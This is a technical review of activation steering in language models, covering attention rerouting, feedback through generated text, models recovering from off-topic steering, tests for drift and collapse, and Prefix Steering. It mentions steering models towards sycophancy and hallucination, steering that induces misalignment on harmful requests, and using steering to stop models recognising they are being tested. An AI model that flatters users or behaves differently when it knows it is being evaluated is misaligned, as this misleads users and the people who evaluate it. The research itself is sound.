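Luo and colleagues found that in contexts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 received 80% of the attention. Steering often moved attention from these focus tokens to the rest, which they call tail tokens, and did so more at higher strengths. The output of one steered model stated that a maths question didn't give the cost of the pizza, although it did.

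Removing all rerouting is not a solution, because query-space steering works only by changing attention. When Luo and colleagues removed the directions that accounted for just 20% of the variation in the keys, most of the steering effect disappeared. Their remedy, key-orthogonal projection, is more selective:

1. For each attention head, they collect the differences between the keys of focus tokens and those of tail tokens on ordinary tasks.
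2. They find the few directions that account for 90% of the squared size of these differences.
3. They remove the steering vector's components along those directions.
4. They use the result in the 20% of heads most prone to harmful rerouting, and the original vector in the others.

For example, if the focus and tail keys differ only in their first number and the steering vector is (2, 3), the projected vector is (0, 3). The projected vector doesn't change the score gap between focus and tail tokens, but it can still shift attention among focus tokens whose keys differ in the second number.

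On Llama 3.1 8B, the projection kept nearly all of the gain in truthfulness and avoided most of the damage to other abilities:

| Method | Truthfulness | Maths | Science questions | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 46.1 | 75.2 | 66.3 | 26.2 |
| Query-space steering | 66.1 | 22.5 | 34.2 | 11.5 |
| With key-orthogonal projection | 65.9 | 66.6 | 65.0 | 25.0 |
| Contrastive Activation Addition | 76.8 | 14.0 | 25.0 | 14.5 |

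The ability scores are averages over several steering tasks. Luo and colleagues chose each strength to maximise steering and applied every method at all layers, so the damage is probably worse than a more careful engineer would accept. The use of all layers matters particularly for Contrastive Activation Addition, which engineers often apply at a single layer.

The results don't show that rerouting causes the damage when a vector is added to the residual stream. Such a vector changes the queries, keys, values and MLP input at once, and Luo and colleagues leave this case to future work. Some evidence suggests that rerouting isn't always important. When Sinii and colleagues added a vector just before the last layer of the Qwen model, most of its effect came through the MLP, and letting it change the queries or keys of any single head made little difference.

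### How changed words become context

The text route can magnify even an accidental difference. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) ran a model without steering on the same prompts, alone and in batches of 32. Batching causes tiny differences in rounding. The model always chose the most likely token. With 16-bit numbers, the two runs chose a different token within 4 to 14 steps on all three prompts tested, and between 91 and 119 of the 128 tokens differed overall. With more precise 32-bit numbers, the runs matched on all three prompts.

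The number of words that steering changes is a poor measure of its strength, because a rounding error can change nearly as many. A better measure is whether the new words move the text in a consistent direction. The two runs in this experiment might have given equally good answers in different words.

*LLM Self-Recognition* provides evidence of a consistent direction. It steered models using random vectors with 99.7% of entries set to zero, then had the unsteered model read the resulting text, which measures U(Y) in the notation above. Alignment with the steering vector grew even though the model reading the text was unsteered, so the growth must have come through the text route.

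The signal was weak at individual tokens but clearer over a whole text. Choosing whichever of two vectors was more similar to the activation identified the right one at 62.9% of tokens, compared with 50% for guessing. A majority vote over all tokens raised accuracy to 84.6%. A trained classifier did much better, but was still close to chance on the earliest tokens.

This growth could occur even if the words themselves don't become more strongly steered. A later token's activation draws on more text through attention, so even if every sentence carried the same faint trace of the vector, the trace could be easier to detect at token 400 than at token 20. To distinguish the two explanations, an engineer could cut equally long passages from the beginning and end of steered answers and run the unsteered model on each one separately. If the activations for the later passages align more closely with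 the vector, the text itself has become more strongly steered.

### When the effect levels off and when it grows

A toy recursion illustrates how feedback could determine the size of the effect. It is not a measurement of any model. Let d(t) be how far the steered answer has moved from an unsteered one at token t, starting from zero. Let e be what the edit contributes at each token, and g the fraction of the previous departure that carries over to the next token. Then

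d(t) = e + g·d(t−1)

With e = 1, the recursion gives:

| g | Token 1 | Token 5 | Token 10 | Token 50 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | levels off at 2 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 4.1 | 6.5 | 9.9 | levels off at 10 |
| 1.05 | 1 | 5.5 | 12.6 | 209.3 | keeps growing |

When g is between 0 and 1, the departure levels off at e/(1 − g). If e is proportional to strength, doubling the strength doubles that level. Raising g from 0.9 to 0.95 also doubles it. All three rows start at 1, so a test that measures only the first token would not distinguish them.

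In the recursion, once steering stops, the departure is multiplied by g at each token. After 10 tokens, 0.1% of it remains if g is 0.5 and 35% if g is 0.9. If g is above 1, the departure continues to grow.

In a real model, several things would make g large:

- **Close predictions.** If two words are almost equally likely, a small shift can change which one the model picks.
- **Self-reinforcing text.** A gushing first sentence makes a gushing second one more likely, and a repeated phrase invites another repetition.
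- **Attention to recent output.** A continuing story may depend more on what the model has just written than an answer that keeps returning to facts in the prompt.

A clear instruction or a fixed output format would make g smaller because it keeps pulling the answer back. Confident predictions would also make g smaller. In practice, the departure can't grow forever because a sentence's cheerfulness has a limit. If g were above 1, the text would be more likely to end in repetition or nonsense than to keep getting more cheerful.

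*Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies* (2026) describes similar feedback in pruning, where removing parts of a model causes errors. Errors at prompt tokens do not change after prefill, but those at generated tokens depend on earlier output and can compound.

*Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) feeds a small Qwen model's output back into it as a "soft" token, a blend of possible tokens. This makes the loop smooth enough to analyse with calculus. In this loop, the counterpart of g is a set of multipliers that describe how small disturbances grow or shrink on each pass. The paper varies the steering strength and traces where a multiplier crosses +1 or −1, because the loop's long-run behaviour can change abruptly there. So strength can affect g as well as e, and a small increase could turn an effect that levels off into one that doesn't.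 But chaos can also occur in this loop without steering. Ordinary decoding picks whole tokens, so these results are at best a guide to what might happen in normal text.

### Recovery while steering continues

Feedback through the text can also oppose the vector, which would make g negative in the toy recursion. With g = −0.5, the departure goes from 1 to 0.5 to 0.75 and settles at about 0.67, less than the 1 that the edit contributes on its own.

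In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain things such as how to calculate a probability, and steered every generated token towards an unrelated subject. The vectors came from sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many directions that often have a recognisable meaning. In one case, steered with a vector for body positions, Llama 3.3 70B began by writing about standing, sitting and lying. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability fairly well while the vector was still active, though the new explanation included an irrelevant law from optics.

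McKenzie and colleagues used a second model to divide each response into attempts wherever it found an explicit restart, and to score each attempt from 0 to 100. They set the strength of each vector so that first attempts averaged about 30. With steering, Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 responses, and its last attempt scored higher than its first in 3.8% of all responses. This improvement occurred in less than 1% of responses from Llama 3.1 8B and from three Gemma 2 models (2, 9 and 27 billion parameters). Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 responses.

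Recovery is not limited to autoencoder directions, since vectors computed by contrasting Wikipedia texts gave a similar rate of 3.6% in the 70B model. Recovery was most common at a strength slightly below the calibrated one, and stronger steering led to repetition instead. An instruction to watch for digressions and return to the subject raised the share of responses with a restart from 7.4% to 31.7%.

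The difference between the models may reflect size, training or architecture. The rates also don't count responses that drift back to the subject without an explicit remark about it. The vectors were unrelated to the questions, so the results may not apply to vectors for tone or style, which leave the model on topic.

**The prefilling control.** The restart might depend on the model detecting the vector in its activations, or the model might simply be responding to its own irrelevant words. To find out, McKenzie and colleagues took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered responses that had later recovered. They gave each one to the unsteered model as the start of its own answer. (This is called prefilling a response, and is different from the prefill pass over a prompt.)

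The unsteered model restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, while the steered model restarted in 2% to 3% in a matched comparison. About 95% of the unsteered model's restarts improved the answer, compared with about half of the steered model's. The off-topic words are therefore enough to cause a restart, so we need not assume that the model detects the vector. Continued steering appears to make both restarting and recovering harder.

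**The matched-prefix control.** Text feedback might also explain why the model stays on topic after a restart, since it now has relevant text to continue from. McKenzie and colleagues tested this with 447 recovered responses, using a simpler relevance score and steering in all three conditions:

| Condition | Relevance score |
|---|---|
| Steered answer with no prefix | 8.7 |
| Steered continuation of a clean, on-topic prefix | 30.4 |
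| The model's own text after its restart | 54.5 |

The clean prefix, which was as long as the text after the restart, raised the score by 21.8 points, so relevant context helps the model stay on topic. The text after a real restart scored 45.8 points above the answer with no prefix. Recent on-topic text therefore accounts for roughly half of the recovery.

The other half could be internal resistance, where later layers somehow counteract the vector. It could also be more effective text feedback, since a passage that explicitly rejects the irrelevant subject may protect better against returning to it than one that never mentions it. Selection may also contribute, because all 447 responses had already recovered, while the continuations of the clean prefixes could turn out well or badly.

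An experiment could separate these explanations by processing the response up to and including the restart without steering, so that the cache holds no trace of the vector, and then turning steering on for the continuation. Comparing the result with continuations from the same point in a response steered throughout would show how much the cached edits matter. Repeating the experiment with the apology removed would show whether the apology itself keeps the answer on topic.

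## Testing a steered model for drift and collapse

A steered answer can start well, wander off the subject and later recover, and a single average score would hide this. Multiple-choice benchmarks can hide even more, so an engineer has to have the model write long answers to find out whether a vector is safe for them. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) steered a Qwen and a Llama model towards and away from six traits, such as humour and sycophancy. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell by no more than 0.5% for five of the six traits, even at strengths where the models' free text had already become incoherent. Scores for following instructions fell modestly, but coherence collapsed at lower strengths.

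### A test procedure

1. Fix the prompts, the decoding settings and the maximum output length.
2. Generate answers without steering, with the steering vector, and with random vectors of the same length added at the same token positions.
3. Score behaviour and coherence separately.
4. Report both scores by position in the text, as well as on average.
5. Repeat at several strengths in both directions, then confirm the chosen strength on new prompts.

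A test that stops generation at 300 tokens can't detect a fault that begins at token 800. The token limit should be at least as long as the answers the model will write in use, and it should be the same in every condition.

Comparison runs without steering help show which failures steering causes, because unsteered models also fail. Jayabahu and Adeleke (2026), in *The Halt Vector*, found that an unsteered 7B reasoning model reached its 16,000-token limit without finishing on 31% to 38% of attempts at two sets of competition problems. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026), which generates long passages of fiction based on Joseph Conrad's story, counts different faults separately. The narrative drifted under every generation method, so steering can't be the only cause of drift. Incoherent language increased most under static steering, and lapses into the manner of a chatbot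 assistant appeared almost only with steering.

The random vectors show whether the damage comes from this particular direction or from any push of that size. Using several helps, because a single one may be unusually harmless. Vectors of equal length can still disturb the model by different amounts, so Raj adds a control that matches the steering vector's off-target effect on the model's predictions, as measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

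To find where an answer loses coherence, an engineer can divide it into blocks of, say, 200 tokens and have a judge score each one. The judge should see the request and the earlier text but score only the current block, since a passage can seem incoherent out of context. Suppose the five blocks of an answer score 90, 90, 90, 90 and 20 for coherence. The average is 76, but an answer that is slightly muddled throughout could have the same average, so the block scores are needed to detect the collapse near the end.

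Averaging each block over many answers can also make coherence appear to improve with length. If 40 of 100 answers break off before token 600, the later averages cover only the other 60. The report for each block should therefore include how many answers are still running and how many have already collapsed.

**Strength.** A chosen strength needs a fresh test, as Raj's experiments show. For each behaviour and direction, Raj chose the strength with the largest effect, provided that a cautious estimate of the loss on three multiple-choice benchmarks stayed within a limit. Raj then tested these fixed settings on new questions. The behavioural effects kept nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.945), but the limits on capability loss were less reliable. With a limit of one percentage point, only 37.5% of the nonzero settings passed on both behaviour and capability, compared with 72.7% for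 a limit of three points and 76.8% for five.

One percentage point is only 15 questions out of 1,500, so chance probably explains some of the failures. But settings that passed could still damage abilities that the three benchmarks don't test.

### What each text measure can miss

**Perplexity** measures how surprising a text is to a model. If the model gives the n tokens of the text probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

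perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

A model that gives every token in a text a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4 on that text. Izawa and colleagues use the unsteered model to compute the perplexity of the steered text, so the vector doesn't affect the measurement itself.

Gibberish has high perplexity, but so does text in an unusual persona that the model plays well. Text stuck in a loop can have very low perplexity. After repeating a sentence a few times, the model might give each token in it a probability of 0.9, for a perplexity of about 1.1. Izawa and colleagues found no clear relationship between perplexity and coherence. In the Qwen model, perplexity rose by similar amounts whether they amplified or suppressed a trait, but coherence fell much faster when they amplified it.

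**Repetition rate** catches the loops. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), which is not about steering, gives a simple definition. If an output contains M overlapping sequences of four tokens, and U of them are different, the rate is

1 − U/M

The paper flags an output when M is at least 8 and the rate is at least 0.5.

In a long answer, this threshold can miss an obvious collapse. Suppose a model writes 1,000 tokens without repeating itself and then repeats a ten-token sentence 20 times. The rate is about 0.16 for the whole answer but 0.95 for the last 200 tokens, so the engineer should compute it block by block.

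Text can also become incoherent without much repetition. *Model vs. User* (2026) steered models between opposing values in multi-turn conversations. In the worst case, a Qwen model's repetition score rose from 0.09 to 0.74. A Llama model's repetition score reached only 0.27 to 0.40 in the four conditions where its coherence score fell to 23–29.

**Output length** is the easiest measure to collect. The engineer should record the number of tokens and whether the model ended the answer itself. A change in length isn't always a fault. The vector in *The Halt Vector*, for example, is meant to make a reasoning model stop sooner.

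Leaving out unfinished outputs can bias the average output length. *Steering Under Compression* (2026) warns that these outputs are not a random sample, because steering towards verbosity can cause more of them and they tend to be especially long. Suppose eight answers each end at 400 tokens and two are cut off at a limit of 2,048. The average is 400 without the two unfinished answers and about 730 with them, and even 730 is too low because those two would have continued past the limit.

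**Judged coherence** is a score, often from 0 to 100, that a second language model gives each answer. It can catch contradictions and irrelevance that the other text measures miss, but it depends heavily on the judge's instructions. The judge that Izawa and colleagues used takes off points for hallucination, which was also one of their six traits, so successful steering towards hallucination should lower the coherence score even if the writing is clear. They did check that the judge's scores were consistent with human ratings.

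A judge may also miss fluent falsehoods. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered 13 models as the models summarised conversations, news articles and scientific papers. As steering strength increased, the summaries first included invented facts that fit the steered attribute, especially when that attribute was sentiment, and became repetitive only at higher strengths. A judge that sees only the summary cannot check it for details missing from the source.

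### Measuring activations on fixed text

Teacher forcing makes it possible to measure what steering does to activations before the words change. Let u be the steering vector scaled to length 1. The projection of an activation h onto the vector is h · u, and the rest of the activation is its off-axis part:

h⊥ = h − (h · u)u

The off-axis movement at a token is the length of the difference between the steered and unsteered values of h⊥. For example, if u is (1, 0) and steering moves an activation from (2, 4) to (5, 8), the projection rises by 3 and the off-axis movement is 4.

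If the engineer adds the vector at only one layer, the measurement has to come from a later layer. Measuring at the layer where the vector is added is pointless, because the projection rises by exactly the amount added and the off-axis movement is zero. It also makes sense to recompute the difference in means at the later layer, because the direction associated with the behaviour may have changed.

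A model's projection onto a steering vector can rise even when steering fails. Jayabahu and Adeleke fine-tuned the reasoning model to reproduce the effect of their halt vector without adding it. In one group of training runs, they rewarded only a higher projection onto the vector after the point where the model could already answer correctly. The run with the highest projection wrote 43% more instead of less, and accuracy on the 24 training problems fell from 81% to 57%.

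In a second group of runs, they trained the model to match the whole activation that steering would have produced. The model from the run they selected wrote 25% less and had an accuracy of 79%. They then compared each fine-tuned model with the original on the same tokens. Median off-axis movement, as a fraction of the length of the scaled steering vector, was 0.27 to 0.30 in the second group and 0.47 to 1.19 in the first. Across the runs, off-axis movement had a rank correlation of −0.80 with accuracy, so the models that moved furthest off-axis tended to be the least accurate.

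Off-axis movement is promising as a warning sign, but the evidence comes from fine-tuning a single model, not from adding a vector during generation. There is also no obvious danger threshold, because even the worst runs stayed within the original model's normal off-axis variation. When Jayabahu and Adeleke penalised off-axis movement during training, the intended movement almost disappeared too, so they couldn't tell whether preventing off-axis movement would have prevented the damage. In a steered model, some off-axis movement may be a normal part of expressing the behaviour. It is safest to use the measure to compare settings and then check the text.

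For each random-vector run, the engineer should measure off-axis movement relative to that run's own random vector. Jayabahu and Adeleke left a random-direction run out of their comparison because they had measured it relative to the halt vector, so the run's entire edit counted as off-axis.

### Repetition and truncation collapse

*Generation Collapse in Contrastive Activation Addition Steering* studies abrupt failures in open-ended answers from a steered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, across seven behaviours relevant to alignment. It distinguishes repetition collapse from truncation collapse and gives a quantitative criterion for each. Some behaviours and steering directions were more vulnerable than others, so steering strength alone doesn't determine when collapse occurs. Steering only the early tokens reduced collapse while preserving the steering effect.

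Two related papers offer criteria that an engineer can use directly:

| Source | Repetition | Failure to finish properly |
|---|---|---|
| *Steering Under Compression* | Repetition ratio above 0.5, or a detector finds consecutive repeats | No end-of-sequence token within 2,048 tokens |
| *Agent MechSuits* | Same sentence or phrase at least three times, almost word for word | Text stops mid-sentence and no later step recovers |

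*Agent MechSuits* (2026), which steers AI agents that work in a command line, instructs its judge not to count refusals, contradictions or short but complete answers as collapse. The criteria for failing to finish cover two nearly opposite faults, not stopping and stopping too soon. A response that ends mid-sentence could have either fault, because the output limit can cut off a model that doesn't stop. Checking for an end-of-sequence token distinguishes the two.

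**Differences between directions.** Izawa and colleagues found that coherence fell earlier and more steeply when they amplified a trait than when they suppressed it, for all six traits and both models. They suggest that amplifying an extreme trait pushes the model towards text it would rarely write. Braun and colleagues' toxicity results fit this explanation. Toxicity vectors caused the steepest loss of quality, and the models often got stuck repeating toxic keywords, probably because safety training had made such text unusual for them.

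But suppressing a trait isn't always safer than amplifying it. *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards and away from sycophancy while testing several defences against it. Degenerate outputs stayed below 20% at strengths from −2.5 to 2.5. At +6, 19.0% of 1,550 outputs were degenerate with no defence in place. At −6, which steers away from sycophancy, the figure ranged from 25% to 57% across conditions. Izawa and colleagues found the opposite asymmetry for sycophancy in the same model.

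The two experiments show that an engineer can't assume the safe range is symmetrical around zero. Because they differ in more than the sign of the strength, it's unclear from them which direction is generally riskier. The safe range also varies between models. In *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs*, Mistral 7B had the narrowest stable range of the models tested. The effect on quality depends on the behaviour being steered. In *Right Token, Right Time* (2026), full steering of Llama 3.1 8B changed all three measures of generation quality more when the vector reduced toxicity than when it made the text sadder.

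### When incoherent output looks like a change in behaviour

Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) show how quickly coherence can fall in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*. They steered Qwen3.5-27B at its first 16 layers and tested it on 313 harmful requests. A judge model scored each response's coherence from 0 to 100, and responses above 50 passed.

| Strength | Responses that passed | Share | Average coherence |
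|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 313 | 100% | 94.1 |
| 3 | 63 | 20.1% | 26.4 |
| 5 | 4 | 1.3% | 4.3 |

When Cao and colleagues added a different vector at a strength of 3 to only four layers, all 313 responses passed, so that strength does not by itself make responses fail.

The failed outputs shown are almost empty or repeat a formatting marker. A refusal would normally pass the threshold because it is coherent. But a scorer that checks only for harmful help would count these failed outputs as safe, and a reader might conclude that strong steering had made the model refuse. At a strength of 5, 98.7% of the responses are too incoherent to show whether the model would have refused.

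The same mistake is possible with any behaviour. Suppose that 50 of 100 unsteered answers flatter the user. With steering against flattery, 60 answers turn into loops, 20 are coherent and flattering, and 20 are coherent and honest. The overall rate of flattery has fallen from 50% to 20%, but the rate among coherent answers is still 50%.

The second figure can mislead too, because the 40 answers that stayed coherent may come from prompts where the vector had little effect. The clearest report gives all three shares: 20% coherent and flattering, 20% coherent and honest, and 60% incoherent. An engineer can report the same shares for each block of a long answer to show whether the behaviour has faded or the text has collapsed.

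Miscounting can also exaggerate an effect. A sentiment classifier may give a high score to "wonderful" repeated 50 times, and a toxicity classifier may do the same for the keyword loops that Braun and colleagues describe. At the highest steering strength in their experiments, however, topic scores fell as the text degraded. A behaviour score can therefore rise or fall during a collapse, depending on how the scorer handles broken text.

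### Whether better models leave less room for steering

The usable range of strengths runs from the weakest that reliably produces the behaviour to the strongest that leaves the text coherent. The online essay *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* argues that this range will narrow as models improve. More capable models are better at interpreting their own output, so they should recover from weak steering more often. Raising the strength to prevent recovery damages coherence. If the weakest effective strength rises above the strongest that leaves the text coherent, no strength will work. This would matter for safety testing, where some researchers use steering to stop models from recognising that they are being tested.

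The essay includes a small experiment on Gemma 3 models of different sizes. The steering vector was the difference between a model's activations at "owl" and "hawk" in a sentence about the caracara, which is a falcon. Each model was asked what type of bird a caracara is, and the experiment measured how often the response contained "owl" at different steering strengths. Five simple Python problems tested for side effects. Smaller models could be steered into the wrong answer, but the largest ones became incoherent before they gave it. On questions about a capital city and a planet, tested only on the three smaller models, the range of usable strengths also shrank as model size increased.

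This is weak evidence for such a broad claim. Each vector came from a single pair of words, and each coding problem counted for 20 percentage points. Model size is also only a rough stand-in for progress, because all the models belong to the same generation. The task may also be unusually hard. In the comments, the essay's author suggests that larger models recall facts through more layers and with more redundancy, which would make a false answer harder to impose than a tone or style. Commenters objected that the experiment used only the simplest kind of steering. One reported that a different method, which derives directions from the model's weights, showed no clear limit up to 12 billion parameters.

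Broader evidence from Braun and colleagues suggests the opposite. They tested 13 models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, ranging from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Steering was more effective in larger models, which also stayed coherent and faithful to the source at strengths that badly degraded smaller ones. For the sentiment, topic and readability of summaries, the usable range of strengths therefore seems to widen with model size. However, they multiplied each model's own vector by the same set of strengths. A strength of 2 could be a smaller change relative to a larger model's activations, which might explain some of the apparent robustness.

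McKenzie and colleagues found recovery mainly in Llama 3.3 70B, which supports the idea that weak steering may become less reliable, but recovery was rare even in that model. A direct test would measure both ends of the range in several generations of models, set strengths relative to activation length, and include tones as well as facts. The essay's experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that a simple vector made from two words could not override a known fact in the larger Gemma 3 models without making them incoherent.

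## Choosing which tokens to steer

How much steering a model can take depends heavily on which tokens the engineer steers. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) compares four application spans by the strength at which most answers became incoherent, using difference-in-means vectors from the last prompt token:

| Steered tokens | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
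| All prompt and output tokens | 3 | 3 |
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| All output tokens | 50 | 80 |
| Last prompt token only | 50 | 80 |

The last prompt token alone could be steered at 17 to 27 times the strength that broke the model when applied to every token. More surprisingly, steering every output token did not break the model more easily than steering one prompt token. This may be because the answers were only 32 tokens long, which left little time for a loop to develop. The model seems to be most sensitive to steering on the rest of the prompt, which contains the request and which every later token attends to through the cache.

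Some papers count steering the whole prompt as part of full steering and others don't. A short span will look better in comparison when the prompt is included. A high limit on strength is also useful only if an edit at one token can produce the behaviour at all.

### Prefix Steering

In October 2026, Zhu and Zhu proposed Prefix Steering, which adds an existing steering vector over a short span of tokens and then stops. The span always starts at the final prompt token, so that steering can affect the first word of the answer. A one-token prefix covers only that token, and a five-token prefix also covers the first four generated tokens.

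The idea comes from a comparison with prompting, where an instruction adds a few entries to the KV cache once and the model can follow it for the whole answer. Zhu and Zhu asked whether editing an existing token could affect attention in the same way as adding a new one.

**When one edit can replace a prompt token.** Take a single attention head at one layer, and a later token with query q that reads the prompt. Each earlier token i has a key k(i), a value v(i) and an attention weight before normalisation of

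a(i) = exp(q · k(i) / √d)

where d is the length of the query. The head's output is the weighted average Σa(i)v(i) / Σa(i). Let n be the last token of the original prompt and p an extra prompt token placed after it. Steering leaves out p and adds a vector r to the activation of n, which changes that token's weight to a′(n) and its value to v′(n). The output is the same in both cases if

a′(n) = a(n) + a(p)

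v′(n) = (a(n)v(n) + a(p)v(p)) / (a(n) + a(p))

The edited token must attract as much attention as n and p together, and its value must be the weighted average of theirs. Suppose that n has weight 1 and value 2, p has weight 3 and value 6, and the other tokens have a total weight of 4 and an average value of 1. With the extra token, the output is (2 + 18 + 4) / 8 = 3. To match this, the edited token needs a weight of 4 and a value of 5, which gives (20 + 4) / 8 = 3.

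Values have fewer dimensions than activations, so many directions leave the token's value unchanged. If at least one of them changes its attention score, a single vector r can meet both conditions. The construction first moves the activation of n part of the way towards that of p, three quarters in this example, to get the right value. It then adds enough of the score-changing direction to get the right weight.

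The steered output matches the prompted output less closely at later tokens because the vector r depends on the query of the attending token. Suppose a later token has a different query that gives n and p equal weights of 1, with everything else the same. The output with the extra prompt token is now (2 + 6 + 4) / 6 = 2. The edited token still has a value of 5, and if the edit still quadruples its weight, the steered output stays at 3.

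The match is guaranteed to hold only when a change in the query preserves both the relative weight of n and p and the factor by which the edit multiplies the weight of n. Each of these depends on one direction in the space of queries. If queries have 128 numbers, the query can change in at least 126 directions perpendicular to these two without breaking the match. If it changes along the two sensitive directions, the error is at most proportional to the distance it moves.

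Steering more positions can make the match harder to keep, so adding the same vector in more places doesn't necessarily make its effect more stable. All the relative weights among the steered tokens and the added prompt tokens have to stay fixed, and each token can contribute a new sensitive direction. With one prompt token and 128 steered positions, these directions could span the query's entire 128-dimensional space, so any change in the query could break the match.

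Zhu and Zhu checked this on 100 examples in OLMo 3 7B, using the model's real attention computation. The error grew as the query moved along the sensitive directions and tended to be larger with more prompt tokens or more steered tokens.

**Trading positions for strength.** The same analysis gives a rule for replacing weak steering at many tokens with stronger steering at one. If attention weights stay as they were, each edited value contributes in proportion to the attention it receives. Adding the vector with strength λ at a set of positions then has the same effect on the head's output as adding it only at position j with strength

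β* = λ · Σa(i) / a(j)

where the sum covers all positions in the set, including j. With λ = 0.1 over 128 equally attended positions, β* is 12.8. If the chosen token gets four times as much attention as each of the others, β* is 0.1 × (4 + 127) / 4, or about 3.3. A well-attended token therefore needs a much smaller push.

In a test on OLMo 3 7B with these values of λ and the number of positions, β* gave the lowest average error of the strengths tried. But the vector usually changes keys as well as values, so it also shifts attention. The bound on the resulting error contains the square of β*, so the rule is least reliable when β* is very large. The rule also covers only the cache route, not the direct one.

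### Experiments with one and five tokens

The behavioural tests used ordinary difference-in-means vectors, because the vector r from the proof changes with every prompt. In OLMo 3 7B, the two kinds of vector had positive cosine similarities at the layers tested, which Zhu and Zhu describe as partial alignment. The theory is therefore a reason to try Prefix Steering, but it doesn't prove that the method works.

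They tested Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 14 billion parameters and OLMo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion. The five tasks were refusing harmful requests, writing positively, writing politely, ending a maths solution with a boxed answer, and ending one with a plain-text answer. They measured general ability as accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, for the first three tasks and on the maths problems for the other two.

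For each method, they chose the layer and strength that gave the most control on 50 tuning examples while keeping at least 80% of the model's unsteered ability. The judge counted unintelligible answers as failures rather than as refusals.

Steering only a one- or five-token prefix often kept much of the control that full steering achieved, with less damage to general ability. This held both for adding the vector and for COAST, an operator that rotates an activation to a chosen angle from the vector without changing the activation's length. On refusal in OLMo 3 7B, steering beyond a short prefix gave modestly more control but did more damage to general ability. Full steering achieved more control in some other cases.

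Prompting was competitive with steering on positive writing, politeness and boxed answers, while steering gave more control over refusals and plain-text answers. Zhu and Zhu suggest that models already tend to put mathematical answers in boxes, so a plain-text instruction has to overcome that tendency.

On OLMo 3 7B, the short prefixes were also compared with steering strengths that fell linearly or exponentially and with two adaptive rules. The one-token prefix generally preserved the most ability, while the five-token prefix gave stronger control with some loss of ability. The other policies gave more control in several settings, but none consistently improved on the prefixes in both control and ability.

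One weakness of the comparison is that it tested additive steering only at strengths of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 times the typical length of an activation. If 0.1 is too weak for full steering and 1 damages the model, full steering might have looked considerably better at 0.3. The first three tasks also limited answers to 512 tokens, so they provide little evidence about drift over several pages.

In the two formatting tasks, the behaviour appears only in the last line. To compute the vector, Zhu and Zhu compared activations at the final prompt token for maths problems with and without a formatting instruction. They then steered one or five tokens of a new problem and let the model reason for up to 4,096 tokens. Steering these short prefixes could still influence how the model wrote the final answer, long after the steering had stopped.

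It is not yet known what carries the effect forward. The attention proof doesn't settle this, because it only compares outputs at a single layer, with the query and context activations held fixed. In a real run, an edit at one layer changes the activations above it, and soon the generated words too. A layer also has many heads, and there may be no single vector that works for all of them.

Zhu and Zhu suggest that the effect could come from a lasting internal state that steering sets up or from the generated words, but their experiments can't distinguish the two. The words could easily be enough for refusals. This is less obvious for formatting, since the reasoning may look much the same however the answer is formatted. An engineer could test this by giving the steered model's reasoning, without its last line, to the unsteered model. If the unsteered model puts the answer in a box when the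 steered model didn't, the edited cache entries were probably carrying the effect.

### Vectors trained for a few prompt tokens

Prefix Steering briefly applies a vector that already exists. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a vector for the few prompt tokens where it will be used. The training data for each concept, such as references to nighttime, consists of 72 instructions with answers that bring in the concept. Training adjusts the vector so that these answers become more likely when it is added at the chosen prompt tokens. The model then decodes without further edits.

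**Why vector and strength are trained together.** Researchers usually train the direction first and then search for a strength, which requires sampling hundreds of answers for every vector. Fixing the strength at 1 during training works very badly. On AxBench, a benchmark for steering towards concepts, full-sequence vectors trained this way scored 0.072 and 0.024 out of 2 on two Gemma models.

Bao and colleagues make the strength α a trainable number as well. The edit is the product αv, and one training step changes it by

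Δα · v + α · Δv + Δα · Δv

If the learning rate of α or v is too high, the edit can grow uncontrollably, and if one rate is too low, the other parameter accounts for all the learning. An analysis of very wide models suggests that, with n numbers in each activation, the learning rate of α should be proportional to √n and that of v to 1/√n. Their starting sizes should scale the same way. For n = 4,096, α starts at a constant times 64 and the entries of v at around a constant divided by 64, so each entry of the product αv has a moderate size.

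The engineer still has to tune the constants, but only once for each model and layer. After that, every new vector comes with its own strength. Joint training also raised the AxBench scores of full-sequence vectors in five of six comparisons.

Bao and colleagues give two reasons why a full-sequence vector, which acts on every prompt and output token, won't necessarily work when applied to only a few prompt tokens. Its strength would be wrong. The best direction also differs, because a prompt-only vector has to work through the cache, while a full-sequence vector also acts on each output token directly. Full-sequence and prompt-only vectors for the same concept had cosine similarities below 0.25, while vectors trained for the same positions with different objectives had similarities above 0.5.

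The cosines are weaker evidence than they look, because vectors with low similarity can still produce the same behaviour, as the experiments on faithful reasoning showed. Zhu and Zhu moved ordinary difference-in-means vectors to a single token, and it often worked. But they had computed those vectors at the final prompt token, so the move was short. They also steered broad behaviours, while AxBench includes concepts as narrow as underscores in variable names.

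Bao and colleagues compared which prompt tokens to steer, using ten concepts per model. They scored each answer by the harmonic mean of three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. An answer rated 2, 2 and 0.5 scores only 1.0, so a vector can't score well if one of the ratings is low.

| Steered tokens | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
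| All prompt and output tokens | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| All prompt tokens | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| First two | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Last two | 0.68 | 0.71 | 1.11 |
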